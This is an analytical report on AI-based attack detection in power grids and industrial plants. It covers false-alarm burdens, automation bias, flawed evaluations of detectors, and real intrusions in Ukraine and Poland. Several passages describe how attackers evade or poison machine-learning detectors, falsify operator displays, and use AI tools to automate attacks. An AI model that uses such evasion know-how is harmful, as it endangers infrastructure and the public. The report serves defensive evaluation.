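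*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and lets them choose, but it does not look for attacks.

### Alarms that people stop believing

Designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds low because a missed emergency does more harm than a false alarm. Psychologists call the effect of repeated false alarms the cry wolf phenomenon. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who experience frequent false alarms trust the system less, react more slowly and respond to fewer alarms.

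Staff also have limited time to check alarms. Suppose a detector produces 86 false alarms a day, as in the example of a 0.5% false-alarm rate, and each takes 15 minutes to check. A single operator on an eight-hour shift would get about 29 of them and spend more than seven hours checking them. If an attacker triggered four more during that shift, the operator could not check them all before it ended.

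CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how attackers can deliberately trigger false alarms to make operators less sensitive to the alarm for a real attack. They can do this with the same techniques that hide an attack from a machine-learning detector. Causing false alarms should be easier than evading detection, since the attacker's activity only has to look abnormal. But each false alarm also gives a careful investigator a chance to find the intrusion, so the tactic works best where staff close alarms without looking for a cause.

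There is some disagreement about how much false alarms matter. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, who argued that false alarms had no significant impact on the security centres they examined. Those centres employ people mainly to sort alerts. A grid operator also has to keep the power supply running, so the same number of false alarms could do more harm in a control room.

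Many researchers propose using more AI to reduce alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 119 publications on systems that filter alerts, rank them, link related ones and summarise them with generative AI. Such a system could save operators hours, but it also gives attackers another model to fool. If it learns from the alarms that operators dismiss, an attacker could trigger one kind of alarm repeatedly until the system learns to hide it.

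Screening can also replace one burden with another. In *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, University at Buffalo researchers found that analysts who use AI see fewer cases but have to verify dense supporting information for each one, a burden the researchers call "explanation load". *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), which draws on a survey of 248 security professionals and 24 interviews, proposes adjusting the amount of explanation to the situation and to the analyst's role and current workload.

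### Trusting the machine too much

The opposite failure is automation bias, in which people accept a system's output without checking it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces it to the user, the system's design and the organisation around it, so training the user addresses only part of the cause. In simulated investigations, *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts pushed analysts towards either over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

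The dangerous way to over-rely on a learned detector is to treat the absence of an alarm as proof of safety. If an attacker evades the detector, the operator won't be looking for the attack either. The risk increases as the detector improves, because an operator who has seen it catch every test attack for a year has good reason to trust it.

Automation can also leave people less able to take over. Earlier research cited in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) found that automation errors have the most severe consequences in the most highly automated systems. This is a reason not to treat human supervision as an easy compromise. A supervisor who rarely has to intervene gets little practice, and then has to understand an unfamiliar situation when the system fails.

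### Tests with control-room operators

Attackers can mislead human overseers by falsifying the displays they rely on. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group believed to be linked to Iran has attacked controllers at US government, water and energy facilities since at least March 2026. The FBI found that the intruders had manipulated the data on operators' displays.

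Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested how operators cope with false readings during an accident. They put a supervisor and a reactor operator in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and staged two kinds of accident in which the reactor loses cooling water. In one, two valves that should stay closed opened over 20 seconds and locked, and in the other, a relief valve stuck open. The operators faced each accident once with true readings and twice with some displays falsely showing normal conditions.

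The reactor core had enough cooling in all six scenarios. The false displays had no statistically significant effect on how the operators rated their workload or performance. In a few scenarios the operators noticed the indicators behaving oddly, and once they joked that it could be a cyberattack, but they did not stop to investigate. They explained that their job is to follow written procedures until the plant is stable, and that diagnosis comes later.

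This is encouraging because a procedure for a loss of cooling works whether the cause is a broken valve or an intruder. But the plant's automatic safety systems also acted, so the operators may not deserve all the credit. They relied heavily on alarms and key indicators to choose a procedure, and an attacker who falsified all of those might have led them to the wrong one. The experiment also involved only one team of two, who saw the true displays first and changed their approach after the first day.

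*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that tested AI advice in a simulated grid control room. A prototype neural network recommended what to do when the loss of one piece of equipment would overload others. The only participant, an engineer with control-room experience, solved a series of problems with and without the advice. Each problem took about ten minutes.

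The engineer often disregarded the AI's recommendations and was slightly faster without it, though the difference in speed was not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, average ratings for different aspects of trust in the tool ranged from 1.7 to 2.3. Heart-rate measurements suggested that the advice slightly increased mental effort early in a task. These results were partly because the tool identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and because some of its suggestions departed from normal operating practice.

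These results come from one participant, so they cannot show how operators in general would behave. They do suggest that operators do not automatically over-rely on AI, and that an experienced person may ignore a tool that does not fit the job. Neither experiment covered the most important case for a learned detector, in which the AI raises an alarm while a falsified display shows normal operation.

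### What people can find out for themselves

A detector can examine only the data that reach it, and an intruder may control those data. A person can get information another way. In the three-bus attack, for example, an operator could phone a large factory at bus 2, or a technician who can read a meter on site, and might learn within minutes that demand there had not fallen. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, recommend training staff to check AI output against separate sensors, direct voltage readings or their own senses.

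The independent source helps only if operators believe it over their screens, and operators in Ohio in 2003 did not. A utility could write a procedure requiring operators to treat the screen as suspect when the two disagree, until someone has checked the equipment. Operators should also return calls on a known number, because an attacker can impersonate a colleague.

Staff also know things that aren't in the data. An engineer who knows that a crew fitted a stronger pump on Tuesday can explain Wednesday's alarms. Gnanasekaran and colleagues found that security centres commonly model normal network traffic but rarely include information about maintenance or shifts. A utility could give its detector the maintenance schedule, which would reduce false alarms. It would then have to protect the schedule, because an intruder could add a fake job to make an attack look like maintenance.

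Finally, people can run equipment without the compromised network. After attackers opened breakers in western Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A utility loses this ability if it stops practising or no longer has enough crews. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when the AI fails. Drills can preserve those skills, and grid simulators can include false readings so that operators learn to recognise them.

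### What guidance and law require

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and covers AI in operational technology in general. The agencies ask owners to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need. They warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns, and that operators who depend on AI may miss whatever it misses. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can invent plausible but false data.

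The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, designers must make it possible for people to understand such a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

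Many detectors of attacks on power grids may be exempt from these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity, but one of its recitals excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector that only looks for intruders would therefore probably not count as high-risk, though a system that also protects equipment from physical damage, for example by opening breakers, could. As a result, the requirement to resist evasion may not apply to the systems that attackers have most reason to evade.

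The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category, to December 2, 2027 at the latest. A utility should confirm the current date before planning for compliance.

In June 2025 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved CIP-015-1, a NERC standard for monitoring traffic inside the protected networks of important grid facilities. Earlier rules concentrated on the boundary of those networks, so an intruder who got past it could move around with little risk of detection. Utilities will have to collect data on internal traffic, detect abnormal activity and evaluate it to decide what to do next. Control centres must comply by October 2028, and other covered sites two years later.

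The standard will give utilities much more data to train detectors on. It will also give their staff more alarms to evaluate, and the Norwegian utilities were already short of people for that work. It does not require AI, set a maximum false-alarm rate, or specify which responses need human approval.

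## What do reported detection rates say about a working grid?

A detector that makes one decision every 3 seconds makes 28,800 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 288 false alarms daily.

Real attacks are much rarer. Suppose that a grid suffers one attack a year, lasting an hour. If π is the share of time windows under attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged windows that are real is

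πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

A one-hour attack takes up about 0.011% of a year. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags 1,140 of the 1,200 windows in the attack and about 105,000 normal windows over the year, so about 1% of flagged windows come from the attack. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 52%.

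### Grouping alarms into incidents

Operators would not treat 1,140 alarms in an hour as 1,140 separate problems. Software can wait for several alarms in a row before alerting anyone, or combine consecutive alarms into one incident.

Waiting for three alarms in a row works very well if false alarms are independent. The chance of three false alarms in a row is then 0.01³, which gives about ten false incidents a year instead of 288 false alarms a day. The hour-long attack would almost certainly still set off three in a row, so about 9% of incidents would be real.

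But the cause of a false alarm often lasts. A heatwave, a line out for repair or a drifting meter can make many consecutive windows look abnormal. Suppose the 288 daily false alarms come in six runs of 48. Waiting for three alarms in a row then removes none of the runs. Combining each run into one incident reduces the work to six checks a day, but the attack also becomes a single incident among about 2,190 false ones a year, so any given incident is even less likely to be an attack.

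Some evidence from real meters looks more like this second case. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) searched for hidden computing jobs in grid measurements. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one method should have produced false positives in 0.12 hours out of 120 if the background had behaved the same way throughout, but it produced them in between 37 and 110 hours. The paper concludes that accumulating evidence over time helps only if false positives are independent and their rate is known, and its data showed neither.

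### Test data contain far too many attacks

The share of attacks in a dataset changes some scores even when the detector stays the same. SWaT, the water-treatment test plant, is a popular source of data for detectors of physical attacks. Its dataset has 449,920 records, about 12.1% of them labelled as attacks, according to *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026). At that share, 93% of the windows that the example's detector flags would contain real attacks, compared with 1% on the grid.

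Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026) provide a more extreme case in *Data4Cyber*. They recorded attacks on a laboratory distribution network with a solar inverter, a battery and controllable loads. About 60% of the 12,562 one-second samples are attacks, so a program that raised an alarm every second would have an F1 score of 0.75. The table shows some of the detectors they tested.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
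|---|---|---|---|
| ExistsIDS, a statistical detector | 99.9% | 63.0% | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 82.4% | 98.5% | 0.772 |
| GeCo, which models the physical process | 52.2% | 11.1% | 0.654 |
| Isolation forest, a statistical detector | 36.9% | 10.1% | 0.514 |

The detector with the highest F1 score wrongly flagged 63% of normal samples. The support vector machine flagged a larger share of normal samples than of attacks, yet its F1 score was still higher than GeCo's. Even GeCo would produce about 9,600 false alarms a day if it made one decision a second. Someone who saw only the F1 scores would pick the wrong detector and not know that all four are unusable at these settings.

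### Simulated grids and ageing recordings

Most experiments on false grid data use the standard IEEE test systems, such as the 14-bus and 118-bus grids, which are published descriptions of a network's lines, generators and demand. Researchers can compare results on these systems without exposing a real utility's confidential data, but they have to generate the measurements themselves. In one set of experiments, Hoque and colleagues generated normal readings by multiplying random voltage angles by H, the matrix that relates angles to meter readings, and adding a little noise. A grid simulated this way has no broken meters or errors in its line data, so a detector never has to distinguish these faults from attacks.

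Real grids also change their layout. *Universal Graph Learning for Power System Reconfigurations* (2025) tries to cover many layouts of the 39-bus and 57-bus systems with a single model. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) tries to carry a detector from one layout to another. It leaves for future work correlated errors between meters, which are likely when meters share equipment.

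Recordings from physical plants include real noise and real faults, but they go out of date. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) gives an example from SWaT, a plant that purifies about 5 gallons of water a minute. In the 2015 data, the level of one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 millimetres. During an exercise in 2020, operators let it range from 250 to 1,000. By then, a valve that had taken 7 to 9 seconds to open or close took 12 to 15. A detector trained on the 2015 data raised false alarms about both changes. Researchers who used the 2015 data for both training and testing would not see these false alarms.

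A threshold can go out of date much sooner than that. *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss* (2026) compared two checks on commands to equipment such as small generators and breakers. One looks up whether a command is familiar, and the other tests whether it makes sense in the current state of the grid. The researchers set both to a false-alarm rate of about 1%, using a week of data kept out of training. In the following weeks, the context check refused 1.3% of legitimate commands, while the lookup refused 16.3%.

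### Random splits make the test too easy

Designers normally train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Many choose the test windows at random, which is a poor choice for measurements over time because neighbouring windows are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector is tested on data it has almost seen before. In service, it has to judge new windows that may differ from anything in its training data.

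Hoque and colleagues measured the effect on the random forest that combined network traffic with physical measurements. Their reported macro-F1 of 0.96 on untouched data came from a random split.

| How they chose the test windows | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 |
| In whole blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Always later than the training data (average of eight tests) | 0.88 |
| The last quarter of each recording | 0.80 |

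Four other types of model also scored lower when the test data always came later than the training data. The largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.87, was in a neural network that examines five windows in a row. It scored highest under the random split but fell behind the random forest under the chronological one.

Even the 0.80 may be too high. The 1,529 half-second windows amount to less than 13 minutes of data. The laboratory also recorded normal operation and each type of attack in separate sessions, so a model can score well by recognising the session, for instance from how busy the network was that day. Splitting the data by time cannot fix this, and Hoque and colleagues say a proper test needs several types of attack within one session.

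### Familiar attacks in training and testing

A test is also too easy if its attacks come from the same source as those in training. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) examined this with data from a miniature gas pipeline. Attacks of 35 types make up 22% of the samples, and the usual random split puts about 48,000 attack samples in the training set. A random forest trained with all of them detected 98.7% of attack samples, but one trained with 5,000 detected about 44%.

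A utility is unlikely to have even 5,000 labelled attack samples from its own equipment, because collecting them would mean attacking its own grid. The random forest needed only three examples to learn one type of attack, but that attack used a command code that never appears in normal traffic, so a simple rule could have caught it with no examples.

*A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested detectors on types of attack that were missing from their training data. For some of these types, detectors with reported detection rates above 99% caught only 3.2% to 14.7% of attacks.

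This bias always favours the detector, so an attack that succeeds despite it can be more convincing. For example, Islam and colleagues evaded detectors that had trained on labelled examples of the same attack, which a utility's detector would probably not have had.

### Can other researchers check the results?

Sánchez and colleagues tried to reproduce the 34 studies in their survey of attacks on machine-learning models in smart grids. They found or obtained code for six. One program, which its researchers supplied on request, ran and supported the published claims. Another ran after several changes and gave slightly different results. The other four failed because files or software modules were missing, or because the data would no longer download. Twelve studies gave pseudocode for the attack but no working program.

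An experiment can be sound even if its code is unavailable. Many independent groups have found that attackers can evade learned detectors, and anyone can verify on paper that an attack of the form a = Hc leaves the residual unchanged. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on choices that are hard to check without the code, such as how the researchers split the data and how long they let the attacker search.

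None of the 34 studies in the survey tested a "sponge" attack, which slows a model down by using up its computing power. Thirty-two examined attacks on integrity, which make a model give wrong answers, mostly through evasion or poisoning. The other two examined poisoning that makes a model too inaccurate to use. The lack of published successes with sponge attacks is therefore only weak evidence that they would fail on a grid.

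Research on defences has similar gaps. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviews defences that use generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks trained against each other). Only 16 of 231 studies had released code. The review also looked at 150 possible comparisons between results that named the same dataset and performance measure. None of these comparisons involved studies that had split and prepared the data in the same way, so the results could not show which defences were better.

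Testing on several datasets would expose some of these problems, but few researchers do it. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection and found that each paper used an average of 1.3 datasets. They also note that operators rarely share data.

### Blind spots in industrial detectors

A detector can score well on its own dataset and still miss attacks that affect something it does not measure. A utility could run several detectors, but each needs its own data and settings, and someone has to reconcile their alarms. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts at RWTH Aachen University to build a single detector for both the network and the physical process.

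Their first approach was process mining, which learns the usual sequence of events from records. It needs distinct categories such as "low" and "high", so the researchers had to divide continuous readings into ranges. The best method of dividing them depended on the performance measure. One method had an accuracy of 77% but a detection rate that rounded to zero, which is possible when most of the data are normal. Two others had detection rates of 15% and 16%. The researchers could compare the methods only because their dataset contained labelled attacks, which a utility normally wouldn't have.

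They then tried a large language model, hoping to avoid choosing settings by hand. Monitoring the whole SWaT plant needed more memory than their computing node had, even with 96 gigabytes on its graphics processor. When they gave the model one part of the plant at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly for every part except one whose readings varied little. They also could not follow the reasons for its alarms.

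The third problem was training data. In a simulated control system, the researchers switched the communication link from a cable to a wireless channel with heavy interference. The average time between messages barely changed, but the standard deviation rose from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds on one link and from 0.02 to 0.67 on another. A detector trained on the cable's regular timing could mistake this interference for an attack. The paper is short and its experiments are exploratory, so it shows that these difficulties exist but does not measure how common they are.

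### From simulation to the field

A simulation contains only the faults and delays its designers included. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, such as *ROAM*'s test of the shuffling defence, researchers connect real devices to a simulated grid, which reveals problems with timing and equipment. A field deployment adds maintenance, weather and unexpected human decisions.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested how well results carry over from a simulated chemical process to a real plant, a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added the same types of disturbance, scaled to each sensor's normal range, to recordings from both and compared 11 detectors. The false-alarm rate was 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of disturbed samples flagged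 by the best classical detector and the best neural network.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulated | Classical, real | Neural, simulated | Neural, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Control loop made unstable | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Sensor made less precise | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

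The classical detectors were statistical methods such as principal component analysis. Detectors that did better on one process tended to do better on the other, but their detection rates did not carry over from one to the other. A utility could therefore use a simulation to shortlist detectors, but it would have to measure their detection rates on its own equipment.

The two processes differ in many ways besides one being simulated, so the drop may have other causes. A detector that flags few samples may also still catch a disturbance, since one correct alarm may be enough. The real plant was in a steady state in 96% of the labelled segments of its record, and steady conditions suit classical methods. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes mode. Demand on a grid changes all day, so the ranking might differ there. None of the disturbances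 adapted to the detectors.

Results from working utilities are much harder to find. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) cites a review in which only five of 26 studies of SCADA intrusion detection used real network data. None of the 289 publications covered by *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* had reached sustained validation in operation. No utility appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates from a long trial of a learned detector.

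The evidence closest to a working grid comes from recorded substation traffic. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector on messages in IEC-104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but only 11% to 35% of attacks that changed the values inside them, which could give operators a false picture of the grid. The detector classified two minutes of traffic at a time, so its false-alarm rate means about 17 false alarms a day.

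### Do simpler detectors do as well?

In several direct comparisons, including Blakely's on the sodium loop, simpler detectors have done as well as more complex ones or better. In *Data4Cyber*, the process model GeCo had about the same F1 score as a method based on many decision trees, but it wrongly flagged 11% of normal samples, compared with 87% for the decision trees. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that a statistical formula flagged a slow attack on SWaT after 43.5 seconds, while two deep-learning detectors took 88 and 112.5 seconds. This comparison covers a single attack, and the researchers were testing their own method.

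Blakely also tried an ordinary limit alarm, which goes off when a reading leaves its permitted range. It raised no false alarms but missed nearly every disturbance until the changes became extreme. A utility should keep such alarms because they need so little attention, and add another way to detect attacks that stay within limits.

In the test of grid commands, each check caught attacks that the other missed. The lookup refused every type of attack on breakers, which the context check did not model. But the lookup passed every harmful command that used familiar values from the expected device, and the context check caught many of these. Together they refused 90% of attack commands, but the lookup's false alarms would still make the combination hard to use.

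Results for the same simple method can also conflict. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) describes a study in which only 8% of the alarms raised by principal component analysis on SWaT were false. Raman and colleagues report a figure of 64% for the same method on data from the same plant. The first study examined a sliding window of readings, which may explain part of the difference. Such conflicts are hard to resolve because almost none of the papers that use SWaT say which version they used.

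Raman and colleagues combined learning with knowledge of the plant by using a separate autoencoder for each of SWaT's six stages. This outperformed a single autoencoder for the whole plant and needed less computing. The equivalent for a grid would be to train a model on the physical relationships that engineers already know, instead of relying on the model to infer them.

### What would a convincing evaluation contain?

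A convincing evaluation would begin with the number of false incidents the control room can handle each day. The designers would set the detector's threshold to meet that limit, freeze it, then test on later data covering different seasons, storms, maintenance and changes to the grid's layout. They would report false incidents per day as well as the false-alarm rate. They would also report the detection rate and delay for each type of attack, because an average across types could hide a detector's failure to catch any falsified readings.

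The designers would test the detector on attack types that were absent from training, and on new attacks that an adaptive attacker designs against the finished detector. They would run the ordinary check, a limit alarm and a simple statistical detector on the same data at the same false-alarm limit. If the learned detector catches nothing that these miss, the utility has no reason to buy it. The designers would also release the code, the data split and the software versions, or let an independent laboratory repeat the test if the data are too sensitive to publish.

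A claimed detection rate needs enough tests to support it. Testers would need to see a detector catch 59 out of 59 independent attacks to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of attacks. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* similarly calculates that two weeks without a false alarm is still consistent with a rate of about 0.9% an hour, or nearly 80 a year.

A utility could run a detector on live data for a year without letting it control anything. Staff would investigate its alarms and record the causes, which would show how much work they create. Few if any attacks would occur in that year, so the utility would have to measure the detection rate separately, by staging attacks on a hardware copy of part of its grid.

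## How have real attackers on infrastructure adapted?

In laboratory studies, attackers often know a lot about the detector and adjust their false data until it misses them. The attackers who disrupted Ukraine's grid and Polish energy sites instead operated or damaged equipment directly and tried to delay repairs. Where investigators know how the attackers got in, the attackers usually used stolen or default passwords. They changed their methods between attacks, but published accounts give little sign that they did so to fool a machine-learning model.

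### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian regional distribution companies, attacking all three within 30 minutes of each other. The official US account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, because the investigators could not review the technical evidence. The staff said several attackers had opened breakers remotely, using the companies' own remote-access software. The companies believe the attackers had obtained valid passwords beforehand.

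The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased some computers, disabled devices that connect substation equipment to the network, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), reports that the attackers flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. The attack disconnected 30 substations at one company for three hours.

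E-ISAC and SANS found no sign that remote connections to the control network required a second login step, such as a code from a phone. The companies also did not appear to monitor that network continuously, which could have let the intruders study it for six months or more. Their report calls the attackers "co-adaptive" because they varied their techniques to suit each company's defences, but it also describes their approach as consistent across all three companies, so the differences may have been small. If the companies had no continuous monitoring, the attackers probably had no detector to adapt to.

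In the next attack, on December 17, 2016, software did much of the work that people had done in 2015. The industrial security company Dragos analysed the software in *CRASHOVERRIDE* and concluded that its makers had built it to disrupt grids and meant to reuse it in other countries. According to *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), this was the first attack on a grid in which malware caused the disruption semi-autonomously. Technical.ly reported that the blackout affected only one substation in Kyiv and lasted about an hour. The attackers also tried to disable protective relays, but failed. Dragos argues that they saw the blackout as the first step in a more ambitious attack.

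In April 2022, attackers again tried to cause a blackout with specialised malware, this time at a regional energy provider, according to *Industroyer2 and Wiper Malware Targeting Ukrainian Energy Provider 2022* (2025), a case study by CyOTE, a programme at Idaho National Laboratory. That October, Sandworm, a group with links to Russia, caused a blackout without such malware. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), investigators at the security firm Mandiant, concluded in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that the group had probably opened substation breakers with tools already present in the control system.

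The intruders had had access since June or earlier. They caused the outage on October 10 and released a wiper, a program that destroys data, two days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques*. Nobody knows how they first got in. Urgent Communications' *Sandworm cyberattackers down Ukrainian power grid during missile strikes* presents their use of built-in tools as a way around Ukraine's improved defences, though using those tools may also have been easier than writing new malware.

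This change makes detection harder, because security software can look for an unfamiliar program, but a command from the control system's own software looks like an operator's. Catching a malicious command takes something like the context check on grid commands described in the previous section.

### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency response team. The attackers also hit a smaller heat and power plant, and investigators took more than three months to work out how.

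The attackers got into the wind and solar farms through internet-facing remote-access equipment that did not require a second login step. Many devices inside still had their default passwords. The attackers corrupted or erased the devices' software, so grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska adds that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped.

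The attack was at least partly automated, but the automation was simple. It worked through the devices in order, and if it failed on one, it did not continue to the others in that part of the network. The attackers tried and failed to break into some operator workstations that no longer had the default password, and left them undamaged.

At the large plant, investigators found signs of an intruder from as early as March 2025, though they could not confirm that it was the same group as in December. The intruders moved between computers through the same remote-desktop route that staff used, which helped them avoid suspicion. On December 29 they released a wiper, which antivirus software did not recognise. Another security program had placed decoy files on the computers and blocked the wiper when it began to change them, which stopped the damage on more than 100 machines.

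Later that day, the attackers tried a slightly modified version, which also failed. It no longer shut the computer down, and it paused briefly between two steps, but it still had to change files to destroy them. The decoys relied on those changes, which the attackers could not easily avoid making. This is the clearest example in these reports of attackers changing an attack after a defence had stopped it. It does not prove that the defence would stop attackers who knew which files were decoys, since they might have skipped them. CERT Polska does not describe the decoy mechanism as a learned model.

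At the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, a steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the company assumed they had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated anyway because it knew about the other attacks. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders back to one of the wind farms. From there, they reached the plant through a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The network let any connected device contact any other, and a controller at the plant still had its default password.

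As far as CERT Polska knows, nobody had used this route in a real attack before. The intruders explored the plant's network for a week, then stopped its controllers and locked them with a password. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity.

Attackers used nearly the same tactic in 2015 and 2025, disabling the devices that connect substation equipment to the network, apparently to delay recovery. But the attacks may not show how a single group learned, because investigators disagree about who carried out the Polish ones. CERT Polska linked them to a group called Static Tundra, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). If CERT Polska is right, the attackers in Poland were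 not the group that Mandiant blamed for the October 2022 outage in Ukraine.

### Has anyone evaded a learned detector in a working grid?

The reports on these attacks describe no case in which an attacker altered data to get past a learned detector in a working grid, and no false data of the form a = Hc. The attackers wanted to cut off power or destroy equipment, and they could do both without deceiving a state estimator. When attackers opened breakers in 2015, the readings correctly showed them as open, so a detector of false measurements would have found nothing.

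This is only weak evidence that such evasion has never happened. Few control rooms use learned detectors, so attackers have had few chances to evade one. A successful evasion might also leave no trace. In Poland, the attackers erased the logs on several devices, and staff at the smaller plant unavoidably deleted more when they reset the controllers. If CERT Polska had not suspected an attack, the contractors might still be blamed for the incident.

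Real attackers disguise themselves mostly by imitating authorised people and programs. At the large Polish plant, the attackers named a new firewall rule after an institution that already appeared in the settings. Intruders at US facilities in 2026 went further and falsified operators' displays. An attacker who changes only the display does not have to get the false values past bad-data detection.

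### What did AI change in 2026?

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that target industrial controllers. According to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the scripts could read and change a controller's data and were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. Energy was among the most targeted sectors. The agencies believe the attackers were exploring sites and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

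The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to attack such equipment, and that it helps attackers adapt to defences. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, made a similar point in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). He said that the obstacle for attackers used to be expertise and is now time, which is "getting shorter".

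Some attacks that summer did have physical effects, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to them. Dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions. Hackers affected water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*. Sabin also cites a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the wider electricity supply. In late August, the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown.

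Experts told Sabin that AI had made existing weaknesses quicker and cheaper to exploit but had not fundamentally changed how hackers break in. They said attackers no longer had to obtain a controller or study its manuals for as long before targeting it.

The FBI's December 5 warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), is mainly about office and cloud systems. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as US agencies now do, and describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, including critical infrastructure. CISA has also responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), and attackers have used one such tool against energy companies, among others, since August.

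An attack on an energy company's email or customer portal counts as an attack on infrastructure, so these warnings do not show that AI agents have reached breakers or turbines. But an office intrusion can be the first stage of a physical attack. In 2015, the attackers stole passwords from the Ukrainian companies' office networks and used them to enter the control networks.

The FBI describes AI agents that make decisions quickly, change a failed request at once and try new passwords as soon as they find them. The automated attack on the Polish farms could not adapt in this way, since one failure ended its progress through that part of the network. A similar attack run by an AI agent might have looked for another way to reach the remaining devices.

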